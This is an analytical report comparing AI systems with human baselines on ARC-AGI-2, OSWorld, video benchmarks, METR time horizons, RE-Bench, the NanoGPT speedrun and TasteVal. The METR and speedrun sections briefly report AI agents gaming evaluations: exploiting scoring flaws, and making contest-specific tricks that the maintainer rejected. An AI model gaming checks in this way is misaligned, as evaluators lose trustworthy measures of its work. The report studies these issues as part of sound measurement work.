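*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the average person solved between 48% and 53% of the tasks they attempted. It bases this on the 120 tasks that ARC Prize uses to score AI, each of which was attempted by 9 or 10 people and solved by about 4.8 on average. The post suggests several reasons why the rate was so low: people with a fixed 90 minutes earn most by skipping hard tasks, some tasks need a lucky idea, and others might have more than one reasonable answer.

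Later AI scores count against the last reason. If many tasks had several equally good answers, no solver could get close to 100%, even with the two allowed guesses. The post's author predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%. In spring 2025, the top models scored under 5%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 technical report*. The best entry in that year's competition, which ended in November, scored 24%. GPT-5.2 soon reached 52.9% at $1.90 per task, less than the $5 people were paid for a correct answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November.

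Developers can practise on a large public set of these puzzles, so the scores may overstate how well models handle an unfamiliar kind of problem. The third version, which uses new games instead of grids, is a better test of that. But a lead of more than 40 points over the average person is too large for details of the human study to explain.

### Operating a computer

OSWorld has 369 tasks broadly similar to Ngo's Photoshop example. They involve web pages, desktop programs and files, and some require more than one program. After each attempt, a script checks the computer to see whether the task is done, so a model gets no credit for just describing the right steps.

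In Yutori's copy of the official results, a system first outscored the students in December 2025, with 72.6%. That system used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ran each task ten times and picked the best attempt. A version that used Opus 4.5 and made a single attempt scored 66.0%. In April 2026, two models outscored the students with one attempt per task, using only the normal screen, mouse and keyboard. By August, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0%, and one agent that could also write code to carry out its actions had scored 90.2%.

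The scores aren't perfectly comparable. According to its *OSWorld* page, XLANG Lab, which maintains the test, repaired faulty tasks in July 2025. The students took the original version and might well have done better on the repaired one. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, advises readers to check which version a claim of human-level performance refers to. Faulty tasks could account for a few points, but probably not for Fable 5's lead of nearly 14.

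This is a large change from 2025, when METR found far shorter time horizons for operating a computer than for software tasks. Part of the improvement is probably that models have become better at finding the right thing to click. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a small control on a crowded screen of professional software. Its predecessor from two months earlier scored 76.9%.

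Progress has been slower than Ngo expected. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human on any computer task that takes a typical white-collar worker 10 minutes. By then, one system, given ten attempts at each task, had matched students who had never used the software.

It is less clear whether AI also beats experts here, because the experts would be people who use the same programs every day. If regular users of a spreadsheet program have the same advantage over newcomers as the maintainers of METR's code repository had, a task that took the students 112 seconds would take regular users 6 to 22 seconds, and a one-minute limit would hardly affect them. They would then need to get more than 86% of the tasks right to beat Fable 5, which is plausible but not certain. Current systems have reached the 1-minute level for operating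 a computer compared with capable newcomers, but may or may not have reached it compared with regular users.

The successor test doesn't help with this question. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* puts the median human time for its tasks at about 1.6 hours.

### Short texts, facts and opinions

Questions about short texts are the easiest part of Ngo's list to judge. SimpleBench was designed to find text questions that people answer better than AI, so it is unlikely to be biased in the models' favor. Yet it reports that models beat non-specialists on the vast majority of text benchmarks, and increasingly beat experts too. Models also do well on difficult text questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra gets 96.0% on graduate-level science questions when it can reason before answering. Those questions take specialists much longer than a minute.

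The usual test for looking up facts is BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4%. OpenAI gives no human score next to these, but a person with one minute would rarely find any of the answers, since a minute allows perhaps two searches and a quick look at a page. People can do ordinary lookups, such as finding a museum's opening hours, in a minute, so they are likely to be nearly tied with AI systems on those.

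An expert may still beat a model when the fact isn't public. A lawyer can say in seconds what a client agreed to last month, which a model can't find by searching. This is Byrnes's objection again, and it applies to a minority of lookups.

There seems to be no standard test with a human baseline for justifying an opinion. In one minute a person can type only two or three sentences, so an expert will probably give one good reason and perhaps an example. A current model can give several reasons, answer an obvious counterargument and cite evidence. Most readers would probably judge the model's answer more complete, but it is less clear that they would find it more convincing, because a doctor's single reason for preferring one treatment may rest on having seen many similar patients. Still, the definition covers most experts and most tasks, and by that standard a model should usually win.

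This evidence, together with the trick questions, is enough to say that current systems have reached the 1-minute level for text. The part about opinions is the weakest because it relies on judgement rather than measurement.

### Pictures and videos

In a minute, people can count things and follow lines, which they can't do at a glance. The picture questions of Su and colleagues are therefore more relevant here than at one second, and their 60-second limit for people matches this level. GPT-6 Astra missed about a third of that deliberately hard set, and most of the counting questions. So in November 2026 there were still many questions that ordinary adults could answer in a minute and the best model couldn't.

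Results on physical and spatial questions look better. ERQA tests whether a model can solve the kind of problems a robot would face with objects in three-dimensional scenes. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% in October, the highest of any leading model. The paper gives no human score, so the result doesn't show whether Argon beats people.

Rao also describes Argon controlling a robot arm that set a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside. The prompt supplied ready-made commands, such as "grasp" and "place", and a grid of coordinates drawn over the camera image. A person does the same job in a few seconds without these aids. A chosen demonstration doesn't show how often Argon fails, but this one suggests that the model's spatial reasoning is good enough to be useful outside multiple-choice tests.

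High scores on video tests need careful interpretation, because a model can often do well without really following the video. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scores 90.0% on Video-MME, an older and widely used test, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video tests by giving models less and less to work with. On 35 of them, models that saw no frames came close to the accuracy of a model that had the whole video. They used clues from the wording of the questions and answers, or from other questions in the same test.

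Models often didn't need to see the pictures in order, even on tests where the pictures mattered. When the researchers shuffled the frames on 51 tests, the models typically kept 96% of their accuracy. A person who saw a clip in random order would struggle to say what caused what. Of the tests from 2025 and 2026, 34% failed the audit before the models saw any images, compared with 19% of older tests. Song and colleagues think the rate rose partly because test makers now use language models to write or polish the questions, which can make it possible to work out the answer from the text.

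Video-MME-v2 is designed to keep models from scoring well by guessing. It has 800 videos with four related questions each, and every question has eight possible answers. For some sets of four questions, the score is the square of the fraction answered correctly, so three correct answers score 56% instead of 75%. For others, where each question builds on the one before, the model gets no credit for answers after its first mistake.

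The gap between 49.4 and 90.7 in April therefore looks larger than it would on an ordinary test. Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting each question right, independently of the others. Under the squaring rule its expected score is

score = 0.25p + 0.75p²

A score of 49.4% then corresponds to answering about 66% of the questions correctly, the 55.6% from November to about 71%, and 90.7% to about 95%. This conversion is rough because it ignores the sets with the stricter rule, but it leaves a gap of more than 20 points between people and models. *WeMM-Video* is mainly about open-source models, so the gap may be smaller for the strongest closed models.

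Some of the shortfall arises because the testers gave GPT-5 only 50 frames from each video and compressed the videos for Gemini. A more revealing result is that letting models reason before answering helped when the videos had subtitles and sometimes hurt when they didn't. *Video-MME-v2* concludes that models still rely too heavily on language. This fits with the audit and with the difference between words and video in the tests of physical intuition.

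This test is poorly suited to the 1-minute level because its videos last 10.4 minutes on average, and the human experts evidently had much longer than a minute. *DataVista* (2026), an October test with 961 videos that present data, also found that 19 models did much worse than people, especially at identifying the evidence a video offers for a causal claim. The closest match to Ngo's "short videos" is still IntPhys 2, where people spotted impossible events far more reliably than 2025 models did.

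People were ahead in all three comparisons, but none of these compared people with the newest closed models on clips of under a minute. The gap on short clips has probably narrowed since 2025, since scores on the other tests have risen so fast. There is no evidence yet that it has closed, and the recent results on longer videos make that unlikely. Current systems have most likely not reached the 1-minute level for video. For pictures, they have reached it on some kinds of question, such as recognising objects, but are still clearly short of it on counting.

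## How long are the software tasks that AI agents can complete?

The best evidence on tasks longer than a few minutes comes from software, because METR has timed skilled people and run AI agents on the same tasks. The strongest system it had measured by May 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. The 80% figure is more reliable, because METR had too few long tasks to tell how far the 50% horizon extended beyond 16 hours.

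### How METR gets from timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks for the first version of the test. Of these, 66 are their own single-step tasks, and 97 are longer ones from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. The other seven are from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and each counts as an 8-hour task.

One of the one-minute tasks is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. In nine minutes, a person can find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster without breaking its features. Kwa and colleagues say that the shortest tasks someone might pay for as separate projects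 take about an hour.

METR hired people with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asked them to finish the tasks as quickly as they could. These people generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI. They made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 succeeded. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 2 hours, the task counts as 1 hour long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human baseline.

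METR next runs the AI agent, which is a model connected to a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands, see the results and carry on. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small practice set, then makes six separate attempts at each task in the main set, with a limit on time and tokens. (There were about eight attempts per task in the original study.) Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, the agent succeeds if it reaches a human standard, which for RE-Bench is the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours. METR also checks for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether a suspicious success counts.

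The software around the model has some effect on the result. When METR (2026) moved five models to a new evaluation system and repeated the same tasks, their horizons changed by 5% to 35%, some up and some down. Only two of the five models' scores changed by more than chance could plausibly explain.

The last step is to fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. It has the same form as the curve for answers without chain of thought:

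success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

As before, t is the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and s the steepness. The fit chooses h and s separately for each agent, and gives less weight to tasks that have many close variants in the suite. For a success rate of 80%, (t/h)^s has to equal one quarter, so

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/s)

With s = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was typically between a sixth and a quarter.

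GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread that quotes METR's report on the model. These two numbers give an s of about 0.8. With that value, the curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 66% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 36% of attempts at tasks twice as long as its horizon. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent can still complete some tasks longer than its horizon.

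### From 30 seconds to 16 hours

METR has used two versions of the suite for most of its published estimates. TH1, the original from March 2025, has 170 tasks, and TH1.1, which replaced it in January 2026, has 228. Ranges in brackets are METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon, TH1 | 50% horizon, TH1.1 | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | About 30 seconds | – | – |
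| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 min (28 to 94) | 60 min (32 to 106) | About 20 min (TH1) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min (1.1 to 4.7 h) | 3 h 34 min (2 to 8 h) | 25 min (TH1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min (1.8 to 21 h) | 5 h 20 min (2.8 to 12 h) | 27 min (TH1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | – | About 12 h (5 to 66 h) | 1 h 3 min (TH1.1, first estimate) |
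| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | – | At least 16 h | About 4 h (TH1.1) |

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, read the 50% figures for GPT-3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 from METR's chart in April. The 80% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of what METR could measure. Ramez Naam, a critic of the chart, gives the 4-hour figure for the same model in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

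METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. This is probably why Lee's figure a month later is 12 hours. The change is small compared with the confidence interval.

For the 1-hour level, the predicted success rate on one-hour tasks is more useful than the horizon. The curve gives 66% for GPT-5 and 71% for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1, even though Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is twice as long. For Mythos Preview, it gives 94% if the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours and 91% if the horizon is twice that. METR's human testers completed only about half of these tasks. Even allowing for those who gave up early, people would have to do much better to match Mythos Preview. On self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria, AI had very probably reached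 the 1-hour level by spring 2026.

The same calculation gives Mythos Preview a success rate of roughly 70% on eight-hour tasks. This estimate is less reliable, mostly because METR doesn't know how long many of these tasks really take people.

### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days, and the 80% horizon every 204 days. They trust the growth rate more than the horizon of any particular model. If the tasks in a suite are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate hardly changes.

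More recent growth has been faster, but how much faster depends on the suite and the starting date:

| Period | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (with TH1 figures for the oldest models) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The change of task suite greatly altered the estimates for some models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. GPT-4's estimate fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. The estimates imply 4.7 doublings in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on TH1, or one every 6.2 months, and 5.9 doublings on TH1.1, or one every 4.9 months. METR says that it had no strict rule for choosing new tasks,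 and that the new ones probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old.

Kwa and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public software projects. The doubling time was only about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. SWE-bench's task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer would need after a few hours with the code, and METR's contractors took longer than estimated on the easiest tasks. These low estimates make the weaker models look worse than they were, so progress looks faster than it was.

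Even so, growth has clearly sped up since the first study. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to about 3.4 hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6 was released almost exactly a year after Sonnet, and even the bottom of its interval is 5 hours. Lee's caution that the latest jump might be a statistical artefact applies to the change over a few months, which the intervals are far too wide to measure, but it applies less to the change over a full year.

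### Why the estimates fail at the top

To measure an agent's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results put only a weak upper limit on the estimate. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that were expected to take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

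The gentle slope of the curve makes this worse. METR's first figures for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, which imply a steepness of about 0.53. If the model's true success rate on 14.5-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would be 31 hours at the same steepness. If the true rate were 40%, the horizon would be under 7 hours. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so ten percentage points is about three tasks. Deciding whether a few successes involved cheating could therefore change the 50% horizon by a factor of two.

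Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty. The top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate with TH1 to 2.3 times with TH1.1. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR now warns on its results page that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR's David Rein wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

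Timing people on long tasks is expensive. At $144 an hour, the figure Kwa and colleagues used for an engineer's pay, four attempts at a single 16-hour task would cost about $9,200. If people failed as often as they did on the original tasks, two of those attempts would produce no usable time. A suite of 50 such tasks would cost nearly half a million dollars, not counting the cost of running AIs on it.

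Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR published a larger update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, although models are weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. Newsroom America gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, close to the 131 days METR found for models since 2023.

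The new tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but the problem with human times remains. Newsroom America describes the tasks' lengths as estimates, and errors in those estimates would cause errors in the horizons measured for the strongest models.

### Who the humans were

Nathan Witkin's main complaints in *Against the METR graph* are that METR relies on an extremely small and biased sample of its own peers, and that the tasks are too artificial to show anything about real jobs.

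He is right that the sample is small. A typical task had about four human attempts, and only the successful ones count towards its length. METR says that most of the people went to universities in the world's top 100, so they may well be faster than the average programmer. That would make tasks look shorter and make the AI's time horizon too low.

But the people timed on the tasks lacked context, so the task lengths are probably too long for a professional in a familiar job. Kwa and colleagues also ran AI agents on issues from METR's own code repository. The agents did worse than their horizons predicted when issue length was measured by the time a maintainer needed, but about as well as predicted when it was measured by the time an outside contractor needed.

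The effect of this error depends on whether it is proportionally the same at every task length. If METR's testers took twice as long as the right people on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unaffected. Kwa and colleagues argue that their forecasts would hold despite a tenfold error. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months of progress at the rate since 2023. That matters little for a forecast of the next decade, but a lot for deciding which level a system has reached today.

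An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious, because it would also distort the trend. Such an error could easily occur, because METR timed people on most of the shorter tasks but mostly used estimates for the longest. Nobody knows whether those estimates would be too high or too low.

Another criticism is that the estimates depend on a handful of tasks in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate of zero on tasks of 2 to 4 hours was based on just six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. HCAST's task topics are public, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training them on such contests. METR's switch to the larger suite a month later partly answers this criticism. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate rose by 7% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which suggests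 that the old tasks hadn't distorted those two estimates much. But GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the worry was reasonable.

METR and Witkin mostly agree on the facts about how realistic the tasks are. A program scores every task, which rules out goals that require a value judgement. The agent doesn't have to work with or against anyone else. Few tasks limit its resources or penalise it for a mistake along the way. Kwa and colleagues list these differences from real work themselves, and METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs.

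Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That seems right if the chart is the only evidence, but he goes too far when he adds that it is hard to name anything of substance that the chart shows. People pay contractors for self-contained programming jobs with a clear test of success, and in about two years AI agents went from failing nearly all the hour-long ones to completing most of them. That progress may not carry over to messier work, and Naam's main argument is that success rates inside AI companies are much lower.

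### Is a 50% success rate too low a bar?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded to the excitement over Mythos Preview in May 2026. He objected that the chart treats a 50% success rate as enough, when these systems' main weakness is unreliability. He also disputed that Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph, arguing that even if METR had run out of hard tasks at the 50% level, it still had plenty at 80% and more at 95%.

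METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at about the same rate, so horizons at higher success rates probably do too. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The result would also be extremely sensitive to faults in the test. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

The figures for late 2025 support Marcus. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled, but the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27, so anyone who wanted an agent to be right four times out of five gained almost nothing.

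Reliability was late to improve, but it rose quickly in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in METR's first estimate, and Mythos Preview's is about 4 hours, nearly ten times GPT-5's. Part of this increase comes from the change of task suite, but that raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by only 55%, which is too little to explain a nearly tenfold difference.

Marcus's point about headroom is also a good reason to prefer the 80% horizon when judging whether AI can do an hour's work in software. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 4 hours, which is well within the range that METR's tasks cover, so it doesn't depend on a few very long tasks as the 50% figure does.

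The horizon is much shorter at success rates above 80%. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 4 hours, its curve has s = 1, which puts the 95% horizon at about 50 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes. These are extrapolations of a fitted curve, and METR has said that it can't measure such high success rates with confidence. But they give a rough idea of the difference between an agent that can usually do a day-long task and one that a company could leave to do it unsupervised.

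How much this counts against a system depends on whom it is compared with, since METR's testers weren't 95% reliable at one-hour tasks either. However, an engineer in an ordinary job can ask a colleague, notice that something is wrong and come back to it the next day. Marcus also notes that a software engineer's work may include overseeing projects that last months or years, which no version of the time horizon covers.

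### Between 2 and 30 minutes, length hardly matters

The straight line on METR's chart is based on the assumption that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by reanalysing METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

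METR's formula assumes a straight-line relationship between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others, as long as it never falls. All the AI models share the same curve, so it describes the tasks and not any particular AI. In a fuller version of the analysis, they also let each task be harder or easier than its length suggests, and let related tasks resemble one another.

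The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether an AI can do it. A model that could do 3-minute tasks therefore needed only a small gain in ability to do 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it required a much larger gain.

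To check that the flat part wasn't a product of the more flexible method, the researchers fitted each version on four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both of their versions beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, but for most individual models the difference is too uncertain to prove anything. The case therefore depends on the pooled results.

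The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding does little to change the estimates for 2026, but it does change how to interpret earlier models' results. GPT-4 performed about as well on 15-minute tasks as on 4-minute tasks, so its horizon of about 4 minutes is less precise than it looks. For software, most of the difference between the 1-minute and 1-hour levels is in tasks shorter than 2 minutes or longer than 30 minutes.

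Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the claim of exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't use units of time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons are in effect a good measure of general ability on the suite, but the values in minutes are misleading in the middle of the range.

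By Lee's figures, the horizon rose tenfold in 21 months, from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It then rose another eightfold in 11 months, with Claude Opus 4.5. Since METR's horizons closely follow the ability scores, the faster growth after 2024 probably comes from a real change in ability rather than from the flat stretch.

The analysis also found that an agent usually either succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt. This was true of 83% of the sets of attempts, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts at the same task were independent. Running an agent six times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of six different tasks, which is another reason why the shortage of long tasks is hard to make up for.

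Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so difficulty may not rise steadily with length among longer tasks either. METR's suite ends at about 30 hours, but estimates for the newest models assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate after that. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of model ability to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates use the past relation between an index and METR's horizons. On Epoch AI's public index, for example, about five points have meant one doubling of the 80% horizon. Todd's figure is much too low if tasks of one day and one week are about equally hard for AI, and too high if difficulty rises more steeply after the first day.

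## Given the same budget, when do human experts overtake AI agents?

Unlike METR's time horizons, Ngo's definition requires an expert and an AI system to do the same task so that their results can be compared. Three experiments since 2024 come close to this. Each gives experts and AI agents the same limit of time, money or computation, and scores their work on a continuous scale that can capture small differences.

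They also look for the time limit at which the experts overtake the agent. If that happens at ten hours on some task, and the lead changes only once, the agent passes Ngo's test on that task for any t below ten hours. An equal time limit is harder for the AI than Ngo's test, which limits only the human's time, because extra time could improve the agent's best result but not worsen it.

### RE-Bench: two hours and 32 hours

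METR published RE-Bench in November 2024. It has seven machine learning research problems that each take a skilled person several hours. One is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further for a particular purpose). Others are to fine-tune GPT-2 to answer questions, to write software that helps a model solve programming contests, and to use small training runs to predict the results of a large one. A reference solution written by a person scores 1, and better results score higher.

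The best agents of 2024 outscored human experts when both had two hours per problem, but the experts did better when both had 32 hours. In July 2026, METR (2026) still described it as normal for agents to lead on small budgets and people to lead on large ones.

The agents' 32 hours can be split into separate attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which follows METR's method, divides them into 16 attempts of two hours each and counts the best one. On the prediction problem, Google DeepMind uses the average instead, because the agent can't see its own score and so couldn't pick its best attempt. The result therefore shows what an agent can find in 16 fresh starts. It is little evidence of whether the agent can stay on track for a day, which was Ngo's main reason for choosing time as the scale.

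Newer models do much better. Google DeepMind reran five of the seven problems, leaving out the two that need internet access. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its slower "Deep Think" mode. The fine-tuning script initially takes 300 seconds to run; the human solution cuts this to 94 seconds, and Gemini's cuts it to 47.

An average above 1 means the model beat the reference solutions. Experts who had 32 hours might still beat the model, since they might beat the reference solutions too. Google DeepMind still considered the score too low to trigger its warning for a model that could do the work of a whole research team.

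### What $10,000 buys on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR's expenditure horizon puts the crossing point in dollars. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Let A(x) be the improvement, in per cent, that an agent has reached after spending x dollars, and let c be what people spend for each 1%. The horizon is the x at which

A(x) = x / c

Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is.

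METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of their ideas have spread well beyond the contest, including Muon, a training method invented for it and later used in large models such as Kimi K2.

To estimate c, METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants about six of their records. They recalled spending about 142 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or a little over 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussion. That gave about 10 hours per 1%, but the model's estimates for the six records were well below what the contestants remembered. Scaling up all the model's estimates to correct for this gives about 16 hours per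 1%. METR priced that time at $150 an hour and rounded the result to $2,500.

This estimate is probably too low. One contestant also spent roughly 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. Spread over his 18 records, that adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two men reported for the six records. METR also left out the contestants' spending on chips, but that was only $3,000 to $4,000 per contestant.

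Six models then started from record 78, set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. Training times vary from run to run, so METR reran every apparent improvement more than 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so both had a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

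Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. At METR's wage, that pays for 22 hours of work, so on this problem the model was about as good as a contestant with 22 hours. GPT-5.5's horizon of $2,300 corresponds to about 15 hours. Beyond these budgets, the agents fell behind humans. By the end, Opus 4.8 had found a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while $10,000 of human work would have produced a 4% speedup.

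The horizons depend heavily on c:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in c changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The agent's curve climbs early and then goes nearly flat, so a small change in the human line's slope moves the crossing point a long way. The size of the speedup is less sensitive to c than the horizon is.

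The contest's maintainer said he would accept only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected tricks that worked only for the contest's exact target, and called much of the rest "mostly fiddling with knobs". The speedup he would accept is about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, which would take a contestant about 14 and 8 hours, respectively, to achieve.

Two things may have made the agents look worse than they are. Agents had already helped set four of the first 77 records, by the count of METR (2026), and may have used up some of the ideas that agents find easily. METR also avoided starting from an older, easier record, because in trial runs the models remembered what people had done next. The results are also already old. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had all been released but were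 not included in the test.

The speedrun is also a poor guide to performance at one hour. The straight human line averages many records, and the six discussed in the interviews took between 5 and 40 hours each, so a contestant with only one hour would usually not set a record.

### Experts and models direct the same coding agent

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research designed *TasteVal* to separate choosing experiments from programming them. Its eight tasks are secret, but they published a similar, unused one. Participants get about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, including German and Zulu, and must select the 500 million that will best train a small model.

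The expert or model under test describes an experiment, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results without comment. The agent isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. Each side can use one H100 chip for 40 hours within a 120-hour period. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours, so the comparison covers more than a normal working week.

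The main measure is compute efficiency. If the best expert attempt reaches its final score after 40 chip hours and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model is twice as efficient. A second measure compares final scores on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert attempt. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Compute efficiency | Final score |
|---|---|---|
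| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24 to 1.11) | 0.84 (0.55 to 1.13) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 (0.22 to 0.73) |

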